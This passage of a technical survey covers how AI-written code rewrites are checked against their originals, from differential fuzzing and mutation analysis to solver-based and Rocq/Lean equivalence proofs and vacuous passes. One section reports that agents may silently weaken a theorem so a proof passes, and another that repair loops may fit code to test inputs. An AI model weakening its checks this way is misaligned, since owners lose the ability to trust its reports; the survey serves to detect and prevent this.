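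A harness that replays saved responses has none to return when the rewrite makes a request that the reference never made, such as a database query for a customer's address. The harness can report this as a divergence, but the rewrite may just have combined two queries into one. Someone has to decide whether the order and number of outside calls count as observable behaviour. It usually makes sense to be strict about calls that change something and more lenient about calls that only read. Recording calls also does not capture the order in which threads access shared memory, so concurrent programs need a controlled scheduler as well.

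Shadow traffic applies the comparison to a running service. A proxy sends each live request to both the old system and the new one. Users get the old system's answer, while the harness compares the two answers and then discards the new one. The inputs therefore follow the distribution that matters most to the owner, although a week of shadowing will probably miss an input that users send once a year.

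Requests that only read data are easier to test than requests that write it. For writes, the new system needs its own copy of the database and must not be able to send real emails or charge real cards. The two databases can also start to differ. If the new system stores one wrong address, every later request for that address will show a divergence. The harness then has to trace these divergences back to the original write, and the new database needs a fresh copy of the old data before the comparison continues.

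### Comparing every output

By default, the harness should compare everything inside the chosen boundary, byte for byte. Every exception needs a reason, because it narrows what counts as observable behaviour. Li and colleagues let each test include text patterns that remove trivial differences, such as different temporary directory names. This is reasonable if the pattern matches only those names, but a pattern that removes every path would hide the error when a program writes to the wrong file.

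The right numerical tolerance depends on what the result is for. Hassnain's tolerance is one part in a million, or an absolute one millionth for results smaller than 1. This rule treats 1,000,000.00 and 1,000,000.90 as equal, which would be unacceptable in accounting software. It also treats 0.0000001 and 0.0000009 as equal, although one is nine times the other. With exact comparison, an ordinary equality test reports a false divergence whenever both programs return the special value "not a number", because that value does not equal itself.

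Sorting the output before comparing it is safe only if the order carries no meaning. Repairing the output first is worse, because the repair can hide errors. The translator RustMap passed its compressor's output through a recovery tool before checking it, and so accepted files that the ordinary decompressor rejects.

Running the reference against itself is a useful test of these rules. A rule is clearly justified if it removes a difference seen between two runs of the reference. If nobody has seen the reference produce that difference, the rule may be hiding a fault in the rewrite, and someone should explain why the rule is there.

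### Filtering out undefined behaviour

If the C reference has undefined behaviour on an input, a difference on that input does not count against the rewrite. The harness can detect many of these cases with sanitizers, which are compiler options that add checks to the compiled program. AddressSanitizer checks for invalid memory accesses, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer checks for operations such as the signed shift in the packing function. For the input (0, 0, 0, 128), UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reports that the shift's result does not fit, and the harness discards the input.

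AddressSanitizer doesn't report when a program reads a variable before giving it a value, but the result may change with the compiler's settings. Hassnain's filter therefore also compares the C program's results at several optimisation levels. It applies both sanitizers under two compilers, GCC and Clang, and discards the input if any run fails or times out. He still had to exclude two defects by hand. In one, a program read old data from memory and no sanitizer reported it.

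Weiss and colleagues use a simpler rule, ignoring a runtime error in the Rust if the C fails too. This rule alone would not discard (0, 0, 0, 128), because the C normally returns a number instead of failing.

A filter can also be too broad. Hassnain added three exclusion rules after seeing the divergences they covered, and a check of 12 sampled decisions showed that one of these rules had removed a real defect. Keeping the discarded inputs and reading a few of them is a useful way to catch such mistakes.

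Sanitized programs run slowly, so a harness can compare outputs first and apply the sanitizer filter only to divergences. This saves time but inflates the number of clean comparisons. With uniformly random bytes, half the inputs to the packing function trigger undefined behavior, so only about 500,000 of a million clean runs would be valid comparisons.

### Shrinking and grouping divergences

A fuzzer may find a divergence in a file of several megabytes, most of which has nothing to do with the fault. Shrinking removes or simplifies parts of the input and keeps each change if the programs still diverge. For the packing function, a shrinker can set one byte at a time to zero and then halve whatever remains:

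| Input tried | C | Rust | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (24, 211, 56, 46) | 775,475,992 | 337 | starting point |
| (0, 211, 56, 46) | 775,475,968 | 313 | keep |
| (0, 0, 56, 46) | 775,421,952 | 102 | keep |
| (0, 0, 0, 46) | 771,751,936 | 46 | keep |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | undo |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 16,777,216 | 1 | final result, after halving |

The final input makes the problem much easier to see than the first, because the Rust code returns the last byte without moving it. The harness has to apply the undefined-behaviour filter at every shrinking step. Otherwise the shrinker may replace an input that shows a real fault with one that triggers undefined behaviour, where a mismatch isn't evidence of a fault. The harness should also keep the original input, because shrinking can lead to a different fault from the one the fuzzer found.

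Shrinking all 370 divergences from the boundary values in this way leaves only three inputs: (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Reading the Rust code shows that the late widening causes all three. Hassnain groups divergences by the mechanism that produces them, so he would count these as one defect. Counting divergences would mostly measure how many inputs the generator happened to produce.

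In triage, each group is then classified as a fault in the rewrite, a fault in the harness, an intended change or a case outside the domain. Hassnain had a language-model assistant group the cases and propose these classifications, then labelled a sample of 12 himself without seeing its answers. He and the assistant agreed on the cause of all nine defects in the sample but disagreed on whether to count two of the 12 cases, so decisions about what to count need more checking than the diagnoses.

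### Planting bugs to test the harness

When a harness finds no differences, the rewrite may be correct, or the harness may be unable to detect bugs. Mutation analysis helps distinguish these cases. A tester plants one small bug in a rewrite that agrees with the reference, runs the harness, and repeats this with many different bugs. The share of bugs caught is a measure of how well the harness detects them.

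Suppose an engineer fixes the Rust packing function by widening each byte before the shift, then deliberately introduces five changes. One harness varies only o1 and keeps the other bytes at zero, while another uses the five boundary values for every byte.

| Planted change | Varying only o1 | Five values per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Shift o2 by 9 instead of 8 | missed | caught |
| Shift o3 by 17 instead of 16 | missed | caught |
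| Shift o4 by 25 instead of 24 | missed | caught |
| Join o1 and o2 with "and" instead of "or" | caught | caught |
| Join o1 and o2 with "+" instead of "or" | no divergence exists | no divergence exists |

The first harness catches one of the four real bugs, and the second catches all four. The last change is an equivalent mutant, meaning it doesn't alter the function's behaviour, so it should not count against either harness. In a large program, though, it can be hard to tell an equivalent mutant from a bug the harness missed.

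The planted bugs that a harness misses can also help improve it. Hassnain's harness for C2SaferRust's Unix utilities caught only 20% of 1,892 planted bugs. He could not show that 935 of the missed bugs were equivalent to the original code, and 619 of these were in code that his inputs never executed. Catching any of those 619 would require inputs that execute that code. His inputs did reach the other 316, so the harness may have missed them because it lacked a particular input value or did not compare the affected output.

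A high score does not guarantee that the harness will catch the mistakes an AI system makes. Planted bugs usually change one operator or constant, whereas a language model may misunderstand a library function. For example, Rust's standard number parser rejects " 12" because of the leading space, while the usual C functions accept it. It makes sense to plant mistakes like this too, taken from earlier translations. Few developers do any of this. Of the 34 translators Hassnain surveyed, only one reports testing its check on translations known to be wrong.

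### Deciding when to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed limit. Weiss and colleagues fuzz each function for a set time and count the translation as a success if no divergence appears, though they note that this is not a proof. Li and colleagues stop after ten rounds. Continuing to 20 raised the pass rate by only 1.4 percentage points and more than doubled the cost, so their limit is sensible for a research budget, but someone replacing a payment system might well choose to run the extra rounds.

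The rule for when to stop testing should depend on what the owner wants to claim. The search for divergences can continue until new inputs rarely reach new code and the harness catches an acceptable share of planted bugs. The harness then runs a fresh batch of inputs. By the 3/*n* rule, claiming that fewer than one input in a million diverges requires about three million comparisons without a divergence. If the harness finds one after 2.9 million, the agent repairs the rewrite and the count restarts at zero. The owner should choose the stopping rule before the first run to avoid the temptation to stop at a convenient moment.

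### Cedar: a readable model beside a production engine

The best-documented example of testing against an executable specification is Cedar, a language Amazon Web Services (AWS) created for writing rules, called policies, about who may do what in an application. One policy might permit users to do anything with a task list they own, and another might forbid interns from creating lists. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does.

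*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two implementations of the core of the Cedar language. A short version in Lean is the specification, and applications use a Rust version with optimisations and helpful error messages. The team could have deployed C code generated from the Lean, but it would have been hard to debug and maintain. They also considered proving the Rust code correct directly, but found that the available tools could not handle enough of Rust.

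| Component | Lean model (lines) | Lean proofs (lines) | Rust production code (lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets and maps | 244 | 681 | – |
| Evaluator and authoriser | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Parser | – | – | 4,114 |
| Total | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 |

For the parts that exist in both languages, the Rust is about eight times as long as the Lean. A person can realistically read the 1,673 lines of Lean with care, and the proofs make reading less critical. They show, for example, that a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy, that the order of the policies does not matter, and that evaluation always finishes. The largest proof is about the validator, which checks policies for type errors before anyone uses them. It shows that a policy the validator accepts will never cause such an error. This proof took 18 person-days, according to AWS's *Lean Into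 Verified Software Development*. These theorems are about the Lean model and apply to the Rust only as far as the two versions agree, which the differential tests check.

Each test needs a set of policies, a request, and data about users and resources. The generator creates a schema first, then data that fits the schema, and then policies and requests that use the data. If it made these independently, the policies would mostly refer to things that don't exist, and the tests would mainly exercise error handling. A second generator also produces policies with type errors. The team had hoped coverage guidance would lead this generator to enough valid policies to make the first unnecessary, but it did not.

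Even with the better generator, 35.5% of policy conditions in a typical run were simply "true" or "false", a flaw that line coverage did not reveal. The team added a generator for more varied expressions, and only 9.7% of the Boolean expressions it produces are simply "true" or "false". It is therefore worth inspecting a sample of any generator's output.

In 2024 the team ran each kind of test for six hours a day on four virtual processors. They say they had no particular reason for choosing six hours, although coverage had usually levelled off by then. The readable Lean authoriser took a median of 6 microseconds per test and the Rust one took 10, so the Lean version was not a bottleneck. Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, reports that about 100 million differential tests now run each night. AWS does not release a version until the two implementations agree.

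By 2024, writing the model and its proofs had revealed four bugs in the validator, and testing had revealed 21 more across Cedar. Ten of the 21 came from comparing the Lean model with the Rust code. The others came from property-based tests, which check that the Rust code alone follows a rule, for example that printing a policy and parsing it again gives the same policy. These tests are valuable for parts that have no model, such as the parser.

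In its descriptions of the ten disagreements, the team clearly attributes two to the Rust implementation and one to the Lean model, which rejected "::", a valid internet address. For most of the rest, the team says only that the Rust and the Lean behaved differently. For example, the two versions measured string length in different units, and the team eventually removed the feature because it confused users. After the tests found the disagreements, people decided what Cedar should do. An AI agent told to make the Rust match the Lean in every case would have copied the address bug into the product.

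Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that testing missed. Three needed inputs that the generators were very unlikely to produce. One of these bugs made the validator run forever, and the team found it while proving that the validator terminates. Another three involved malformed policies or schemas, which the generators did not produce. The last three were in parts of the programming interface that no test called. Longer fuzzing might have found the first three, but the other six required new generators or new tests.

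A later project at AWS is closer to a rewrite. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes Lean programs that analyse Cedar policies, for instance to determine whether two sets of policies allow exactly the same requests. Developers used the Lean programs as a prototype, then ported them to Rust for production. The Lean version remains the reference for daily differential tests. Its 2,239 lines of model code took 158 hours to write, and its 21,747 lines of proof took another 505 hours.

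The reference must also be updated as the product changes. When Cedar gained support for dates and times, updating its main Lean model and proofs took 26 working days, partly because the team had to resolve ambiguities in the written proposal. Extending Torlak's analyses took another eight working days.

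## How equivalence is proved rather than tested

A proof of equivalence covers every input in *D*, including the single 64-bit value that 200 million random runs would almost certainly miss. Because equivalence is undecidable in general, every proof method either works only on certain kinds of programs or sometimes stops without an answer.

### Asking a solver for a difference

Code without loops is the easiest to check. A tool translates each function into a formula over bit vectors, which are fixed-length rows of bits that shift and overflow like machine integers. It adds the condition that the two outputs differ and gives the result to a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a formula. If the solver finds such values, it returns them as a *model*, which is a divergence. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no such values exist, so the functions are equivalent.

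For the byte-packing function, let z(b) be the byte b with 24 zero bits added in front. Once the owner has repaired the undefined shift, the C and the released Rust become

```
R = z(o1) | (z(o2) << 8) | (z(o3) << 16) | (z(o4) << 24)
W = z(o1) + z(o2) + z(o3) + z(o4)
```

and the query is *R* ≠ *W*. One possible model is (0, 1, 0, 0), for which the C returns 256 and the Rust returns 1.

Suppose an engineer now corrects the Rust by widening each byte before the shift, but keeps the plus signs:

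```
V = z(o1) + (z(o2) << 8) + (z(o3) << 16) + (z(o4) << 24)
```

The query *R* ≠ *V* is unsatisfiable because the shifted bytes occupy separate positions. The additions therefore never produce a carry, and without carries `+` and `|` give the same 32 bits.

This argument covers all 4,294,967,296 inputs without running any of them. It works equally well for eight bytes packed into a 64-bit number, where trying every input would take hundreds of thousands of years. A solver can also determine whether a planted change that a harness missed is an equivalent mutant.

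Chip designers use the same idea. They build a circuit called a miter, which feeds the same inputs to two circuits and joins each pair of matching outputs with a gate that gives 1 if the two differ. They then combine the gates' outputs into one and ask a solver whether it can ever be 1.

A solver can also run out of time. Multiplication is a common cause, because the middle bits of a product depend on nearly all the input bits. A solver that handles the packing function in an instant can time out when comparing two different ways of multiplying 64-bit numbers. A pipeline should never record a timeout as a pass, because a timeout is not evidence of equivalence.

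### Unrolling loops to a bound

A loop may run any number of times, so a tool can't write out all its steps in one formula. Bounded model checking copies the loop body a fixed number of times to produce loop-free code, then runs the same solver query as before.

Suppose a C function adds up a list of bytes in a 32-bit total, and the rewrite uses a 16-bit total. The largest 16-bit number is 65,535, which is exactly 257 × 255, so the two functions agree on every list of up to 257 bytes. A bounded check limited to lists of that length correctly passes, but the functions can differ once a list reaches 258 bytes.

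A well-designed tool also uses the solver to check whether the loop could continue past the limit. If it can't, as with a loop over exactly four bytes, the proof covers every input. Otherwise, the proof covers only runs within the limit, and the tool should report that limit along with the pass.

VERT translates C to Rust with a language model. According to *HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026), it compiles the C to WebAssembly, turns that into a second Rust program, and compares the model's Rust with this reference. The comparison stops at a fixed number of loop steps and a fixed depth of recursion (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026, *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*).

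### Symbolic execution of both programs

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of numbers. Where a branch could go either way, it follows both directions and records the condition for each. This produces a list of paths, each with its condition and its outputs written in terms of the inputs. If the tool has explored every path of both programs, a solver can look for an input on which the outputs differ.

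Dasu and colleagues apply this to eBPF programs, which Linux loads into its kernel to watch system calls or filter network traffic. Their system, Heimdall, has a language model translate each program from C to Rust. Heimdall then compiles both versions to the same bytecode and executes both symbolically, so it does not have to model the differences between C and Rust source code. The solver Z3 then looks for a difference in the return value, the stored tables or the emitted events.

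One of their examples counts how often each process reads data. If the table already has a count *v* for process *k*, the program stores *v* + 1, and otherwise it stores 1. That gives two paths. The table can be large, so Heimdall compares the two programs' tables at one arbitrary key *q*:

count(*q*) = *v* + 1 if *q* = *k* and *k* was present,
count(*q*) = 1 if *q* = *k* and *k* was absent,
count(*q*) = the old value if *q* ≠ *k*.

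Since the solver may choose *q*, it will find any difference in the table. If the Rust stored 0 for a new process where the C stores 1, the solver could expose the difference by choosing a table without *k* and setting *q* = *k*. Heimdall also compares whether *q* is present, because a program that reads the table later can distinguish a missing entry from one that holds 0.

Heimdall produced fully verified translations for 109 of 115 programs, at an average of $3.04 and 17.7 minutes each. It verified some of the entry points for three others, and the last three exceeded its limits. In a trial on 51 of the programs, coding agents without Heimdall always produced Rust that compiled, but only 6 to 11 translations passed the equivalence check, depending on the model. With Heimdall's feedback, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 50 that passed. These figures may overstate how badly the unaided agents did.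 Across the whole trial, more than a quarter of the equivalence failures came from keeping data in a global variable where the other version used a table, or the reverse, and a program's owner might accept that difference if the software that reads the data changed too.

In Heimdall, "verified" means that the two programs are equivalent, assuming that every call to a kernel helper function succeeds and that memory nobody has written to contains zeros. The second assumption matters for programs like `bashreadline`, whose C version sends out an 84-byte record without clearing it first, so the unused bytes can reveal kernel addresses. The Rust version clears the record, and without the assumption the check would reject it because of that difference.

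The assumption about helpers leaves a larger gap. Dasu and colleagues found 137 places in the 115 programs where the C code doesn't check whether a helper failed, and they cite reports of such failures in production. A Rust version that returns early after a failed read passes the check even if the C code would have continued and sent the event. Returning early is often better, but the proof doesn't cover it, so someone has to test or read those branches separately.

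### RustAssure: comparing the shapes of formulas

*RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) also executes C and Rust symbolically, but it compares the results as graphs instead of using a solver. It represents each output formula as a graph, counts the edits needed to turn one graph into the other, and treats a distance of zero as equivalence. Bai and Palit chose this method because it was simpler to build.

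Comparing the shapes of graphs can reject correct code, because *x* + *x* and 2*x* are always equal but have different graphs. It can also accept wrong code if the tool simplifies the graphs too much. The Rust compiler inserts steps that widen numbers, and RustAssure removes those it treats as redundant. Adding the bytes 200 and 100 gives 300 if they are widened first, but 44 if only their sum is widened. If a tool removed the widening steps from both graphs, they would look the same. A distance of zero is therefore reliable only if the simplification rules preserve what the code computes.

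The method finds faults that ordinary tests miss. In a Unicode library, a C function reports the first byte of an invalid character, so for the bytes C2 41 (in hexadecimal) it reports C2. One translation instead reported 02, a value left over from incomplete decoding. The library's tests check the function's return value on invalid text but not the byte it reports. Bai and Palit found 20 functions with semantic bugs of this sort across four language models.

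GPT-4o translated 158 of the 176 C functions in five codebases into Rust that compiled, and 72% of the output values from these functions had a distance of zero. This is not the share of functions that are correct, because one function can have several output values. The symbolic runs executed between 73% and 91% of the instructions in GPT-4o's Rust, depending on the codebase. Some of the remaining instructions may be unreachable, but a match does not show that the Rust and C agree on reachable paths the tool did not explore.

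RustAssure also replaces each called function with a stub that returns a fresh symbol, so it can check one function before the others compile. If the stub returns the same symbol whatever arguments it receives, the check cannot detect when the Rust code passes a wrong one. Bai and Palit reported finding no missed bugs in two libraries they tested and reviewed by hand, although Hassnain's re-test found the confusion between empty and quoted fields described earlier.

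### Matching loops step by step

Unbounded proofs about loops usually work by induction. The prover finds points where the two programs correspond and shows that each stretch of code from one such point to the next preserves the correspondence.

*Semantic Program Alignment for Equivalence Checking* (Churchill, Padon and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of two functions that flip every bit in a list of 32-bit numbers. One function, *f*, handles one number at a time. The other, *g*, handles two at a time, after dealing with the first number separately if the length is odd. To compare them, a prover can build a product program, a single program that does the work of both. Running all of *f* and then all of *g* would be a valid product, but the prover would have to describe the complete effect of each loop. Pairing one pass of *f* with one pass of *g* fails because *g* gets ahead. The proof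 becomes easy if the product pairs two passes of *f* with one pass of *g*.

For a list of five numbers, *f* goes through states in which it has flipped 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 of them, while *g* goes through 0, 1, 3 and 5. The states to pair are those with equal counts. Let *n* be the length of the list and *i* the number of elements flipped so far. Whenever both functions are about to start a paired step, three facts hold: both have flipped *i* numbers, *n* − *i* is even, and their memories are identical. The proof checks these facts at each stage:

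- At the start, if *n* is odd, both functions flip the first number, which leaves an even number to do. If *n* is even, neither has flipped anything yet.
- If any numbers remain, there are at least two. Two passes of *f* and one pass of *g* flip the same two numbers, and the number remaining stays even.
- Both functions stop when *i* = *n*, and their memories are then identical.

None of these checks involves a complete loop, so a solver can do each one with bit vectors. By induction, the functions agree on lists of every length. Researchers use the term "simulation relation" for a correspondence that every step preserves.

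The hard part is finding the right pairing automatically. Churchill and colleagues run both functions on test inputs, guess a condition that marks matching states, and use the recorded runs to propose facts that should hold at those states. A solver then has to prove these facts for all inputs, so a misleading test can make the tool return "unknown" but cannot make it accept two functions that differ.

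They used the method to verify 56 benchmark loops that the compilers GCC and Clang had vectorised, meaning rewritten to process several elements per instruction. They also verified the GNU C Library's hand-optimised version of `strlen`, which finds the length of a string. The `strlen` result is more relevant to machine-written code because the tool had no list of the programmer's changes. The tool also works on x86-64 machine code, so its results do not depend on a compiler being correct.

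Their definition of equivalence requires two functions that both terminate normally to leave the same memory contents and output registers. Unusually, it also counts two functions as equivalent if one crashes and the other runs forever. That makes sense for compiler optimisations, but the owner of a network service would probably want to distinguish a crash, after which the service can restart, from a hang.

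### Rewriting both programs into a common form

Some tools prove equivalence by applying algebraic rules instead of searching for a difference. They use an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal. The tool adds the expressions for both programs' outputs to the graph, then applies rules such as *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* and merges groups when a rule shows their expressions are equal. If both outputs end up in the same group, the programs are equivalent. For the packing function, the main rule needed is that *a* + *b* equals *a* | *b* when the two numbers have no 1 in the same bit position.

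HEC uses e-graphs to compare programs in MLIR, a framework for the intermediate code between source and machine code. Its rules cover changes to loops as well as arithmetic, which suits compiler optimisations because they mostly follow known patterns. A language model may reorganise a program in a way that no rule describes, and then the two outputs stay in separate groups even if the programs are equivalent. The rules are also part of the trusted base, because a wrong rule can make different programs appear equivalent. For example, without its condition, the rule about *a* + *b* would make 1 + 1 equal to 1 | 1, which is 1.

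### Proving each translation

Another way to trust a translation is to prove once that the translator is correct for every program it will process. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq. Rocq is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write proofs and a small part, the kernel, checks every step. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the work at about three person-years and 42,000 lines. The proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel, with the proof assistant Isabelle took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

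Nobody can prove a language model correct this way, because it doesn't follow a fixed procedure that a theorem could describe. Translation validation instead checks each translation after it is produced, so it doesn't matter how the translator works or whether it gives a different answer next time. But every new translation, and every later change to it, needs its own proof. That used to be a serious drawback for code with no predictable structure, but AI systems that write proofs have made it much smaller.

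Kim and colleagues built R2C2 to prove in Rocq that a Rust translation refines its C original. One difficulty is that C and Rust store the same data differently. A C array and a Rust `Vec`, which is a growable list, have different layouts, so R2C2 can't require the two functions to start with identical memory, as Churchill and colleagues can. Instead, it describes both as representations of the same abstract list. For each program it generates a driver, which is code that converts an abstract input to the right layout, runs the function and converts the results back.

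The running example is a function that checks a list for duplicates. The C version copies the list to an array, sorts it and compares neighbours in a loop. The Rust version copies it to a `Vec`, sorts that and uses library methods to examine each pair of neighbours. After sorting, both versions hold the same abstract list. The proof shows that when the C loop is at position *i*, the Rust version is at the pair that starts at *i* − 1, so both compare the same two numbers and either both find a duplicate or both move on to the next pair.

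R2C2 compiles both programs to LLVM IR, an intermediate language used by the Clang and Rust compilers, and does the proof there. Most of the proof is the same for every translation, and Kim and colleagues proved that part in advance. An AI agent writes the rest, a step-by-step comparison of the two functions, and the Rocq kernel checks it.

R2C2 was tested on translations of 519 C programs from VERT's benchmark suite. It proved 486 of them correct with no limit on loop steps and found three that were wrong. The other 30 had neither a proof nor a confirmed fault. Each program took an average of 23.3 minutes and cost an average of $2.91. The programs are short, averaging 13.3 lines with a maximum of 154. If cost grew in proportion to length, validating a program as long as Bun's original 535,496 lines would cost about $117,000. The true figure could be much higher, because larger programs have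 more shared state to track.

When the C code has undefined behaviour, a proof about the compiled code can fail even though the translation is acceptable under the C standard. A compiler may give a definite result to an operation that the standard leaves undefined, as compilers generally do for the packing function's shift into the sign bit. The proof would then require the Rust to return that same result. Kim and colleagues therefore advise users to review each counterexample before concluding that a translation is wrong.

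### Proofs written by agents

A proof from an AI agent is easier to trust than code from the same agent, because the proof assistant's kernel rejects any invalid step. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes using Claude Opus 4.6 to prove that one stage of CertiRocq, a compiler for functional programs, preserves meaning. The agent wrote about 7,800 lines of Rocq in four days. The paper's author had spent several months writing a comparable proof by hand.

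The agent had that earlier proof, about a related stage of the same compiler, as a model to follow. The author chose which part to prove next and explained the reasoning in words when the agent got stuck, but wrote none of the proof code. A new rewrite of an ordinary program may have no similar proof to copy, so although four days is encouraging for experts with good examples, it is a poor estimate of how long a proof would take anyone else.

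The author also warns that models may silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. The packing function shows how serious this can be. The theorem that someone wants is

for all o1, o2, o3, o4: *R*(o1, o2, o3, o4) = *W*(o1, o2, o3, o4).

An agent that can't prove this for the faulty Rust could instead prove

for all o1: *R*(o1, 0, 0, 0) = *W*(o1, 0, 0, 0).

The second theorem is true, since the faulty function matches the C code whenever the last three bytes are zero. The kernel would accept the proof, because it checks only that a proof establishes the stated theorem and cannot check whether that theorem is the one the owner wanted.

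The remedy is to prevent the agent from writing or changing the theorem. R2C2 generates the statement from a template and lets the proving agent change only its own proof files. It then checks that the agent has added no axioms, which Rocq accepts without proof, and has left no steps unfinished. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes similar precautions for a Lean proof written by a team of agents. A separate tool confirmed that the theorem matched the statement in Lean's standard mathematical library and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

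One part of R2C2's statement still comes from an agent. Before the proof begins, an agent separate from the one that writes the proof decides which C argument corresponds to which Rust argument, and the drivers depend on this matching. Suppose the C function returns *a* − *b* and the Rust function mistakenly returns *b* − *a*. If the agent matched the first argument of each function with the second argument of the other, the two functions would agree on every input and the proof would succeed. A person or a simple program should therefore confirm the matching, which is only a few lines long, even though Kim and colleagues are right that nobody has to trust the agent that writes the proof.

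Proof tools are also starting to handle larger programs in everyday use. The Cedar team had found the available tools too limited to verify their Rust code directly, but Lean (2026) describes a Microsoft project that verifies Rust code. Engineers there are rewriting the cryptographic library SymCrypt in Rust. They use a tool called Aeneas to translate safe Rust into Lean, where they verify it. The project does not restrict programmers to a subset of Rust chosen for verification, and the engineers adapt the proofs as the code changes.

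*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports a more automated experiment, in which agents study a codebase, write specifications and prove theorems with almost no human work. On three codebases, the agents produced more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The bugs are better evidence of value than the number of theorems, because a theorem can be true and still have little bearing on whether a program works.

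### Reading a verdict

The meanings of "verified" and "equivalent" vary from one system to another. Anyone relying on either verdict needs to know its limits, how the system treats memory and called functions, and which parts of the system must be correct for the verdict to hold.

| System | Limits | Memory and called functions | Trusted base |
|---|---|---|---|
| RustAssure | 180 minutes of symbolic execution; slices of 100 elements | Rust structures forced into C's layout; called functions replaced by stubs | KLEE (the symbolic execution engine), rules for simplifying and comparing graphs |
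| Heimdall | 50,000 paths | Unwritten memory reads as zero; 56 helper models, with every call succeeding | Symbolic execution engine, equivalence checker, Z3 |
| Churchill and colleagues | No limit on loop steps | Both functions start with the same registers, stack and heap | Solver, model of x86-64 instructions |
| R2C2 | No limit on loop steps; inputs restricted by the user | Formal model of LLVM memory; models of 25 C and 49 Rust library functions | Rocq kernel, LLVM semantics and parser, library models, argument matching |

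R2C2 sets no limit on loop steps, but its verdict is still conditional. The theorem covers only the permitted inputs, which Kim and colleagues chose by hand for each program, for instance by requiring a number to be positive. It also relies on the descriptions of Rust's library functions. If the description of a sorting function were wrong, the kernel would still accept proofs that use it. Extending the result to the program that users run also requires assuming that the compilers are correct.

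Heimdall's trusted base contains no proof assistant, so Dasu and colleagues tested it against independent implementations. For each of 43 bytecode instructions, they compared their engine with an existing interpreter on 200 random inputs. The results eventually matched for every instruction, and the comparison exposed a bug in the interpreter. They then ran ten network programs in the Linux kernel on 200 packets each and found no disagreement with the engine. Differential testing is therefore still useful when the final check is a proof, because the software that produces the proof can have bugs.

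### Vacuous passes

A vacuous pass is a check that succeeds because it never reached the comparison it was meant to make. In a fuzzing harness, a vacuous pass shows up as a count of zero comparisons. A solver doesn't count comparisons, and it gives the same answer whether it has ruled out four billion inputs or none.

A solver's query usually includes assumptions, so its full form is

*A* and (*R* ≠ *W*),

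where *A* describes the permitted inputs. Suppose one engineer adds the assumption that o4 is below 128, to exclude the undefined shift. Another engineer, who wants to study the sign bit, adds the assumption that o4 is at least 128. No input satisfies both. The query is then unsatisfiable whatever the functions do, and even the released Rust, which only adds up the bytes, passes as equivalent.

Loops can cause the same problem. If a function always reads an eight-byte header before returning, and a bounded checker follows its loop for only four steps, no run reaches the end. A tool that discards unfinished runs then compares no outputs, so it finds no difference. VERT accepted some of its translations through vacuous passes.

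Refinement allows any behaviour where the reference is undefined, so if a mistake makes the whole reference undefined, every rewrite refines it. The framework behind R2C2 treats a call to a function that no linked module defines as undefined behaviour. If a C program called a library function missing from the C models, any Rust behaviour after that call would count as a refinement. Kim and colleagues modelled the functions that their benchmarks use, so the risk is for anyone who applies the method to new programs.

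Several tests can expose a vacuous pass:

1. Ask the solver to satisfy *A* alone, without the condition that the outputs differ. It should return an input, which the tester can then run through both programs.
2. Replace the comparison with one that always fails. If the check still passes, no run reaches the comparison.
3. Give the checker a rewrite that is known to be wrong. It should reject it.

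The first two tests do not detect a check that is almost vacuous. If someone mistakenly writes "o4 < 1" instead of "o4 < 128", the assumptions still permit more than 16 million inputs and the solver still compares the outputs. But o4 is always zero, so a rewrite that shifts o4 by 25 places instead of 24 passes. Planting a bug in that shift reveals the mistake, so the known-wrong rewrites should include at least one fault for each input and each branch.

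Dasu and colleagues tested Heimdall's checker on programs known to be wrong. It rejected every pair in a set of program pairs chosen to behave differently. They also changed single fields in bytecode programs and used a separate interpreter to confirm that each change altered the program's behaviour. The checker caught all 119 of these mutants. If they were a random sample of such changes, the checker would miss less than about 2.5% of them, with 95% confidence by the 3/*n* rule.

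They also ran 359 checks that compared a program with itself, and the checker returned "equivalent" every time. These checks can only reveal false alarms, though they are presented as a test of soundness. A checker that always returned "equivalent" would pass all 359, even though it would fail on the first mutant.

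## Controlled studies of how often accepted rewrites are wrong

Developers of a translator usually report how many of its rewrites passed their check. Finding out how many of those passes were mistakes requires comparing the accepted rewrites with the reference again, using a different harness and new inputs. Concern about weak tests dates back to EvalPlus (2023), which, according to Hassnain's summary, showed that such tests overstate the correctness of code written by language models. Hassnain re-tests C-to-Rust translations for the same problem.

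### Re-testing eleven translators

Hassnain started from 69 C-to-Rust projects and kept the 34 that use a language model and report a success rate from an automated check. In 25 of these, a repair loop runs the Rust on test inputs and the model revises the code when something goes wrong. Only six of the 25 report results on held-out inputs that the loop did not use, and two of those cover only part of their programs. The success rates of the other 19 may therefore partly reflect how well the model fitted its code to the test inputs.

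Eleven of the 34 release the original C and their own Rust in a form that others can run, and Hassnain re-tested all eleven. He found 160 defects in 126 translations. Of these, 93 are wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs, and 54 appear only on malformed or extreme inputs. Another 12 are cases where the translation departs from the original C because it includes a later correction or matches the expected result stored with the tests. The last involves shifting a negative number to the right.

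The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the 126 defective translations, including 56 with an outright error.

| System | Translations re-tested | Defective | Defective but accepted | Planted bugs caught by the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 functions | 48 | 48 | at least 78% (numbers), 60% (arrays and floats) |
| FLOURINE | 286 files | 6 | 0 | 88% (numeric functions) |
| ACTOR | 149 programs and libraries | 36 | 26 | at least 42% |
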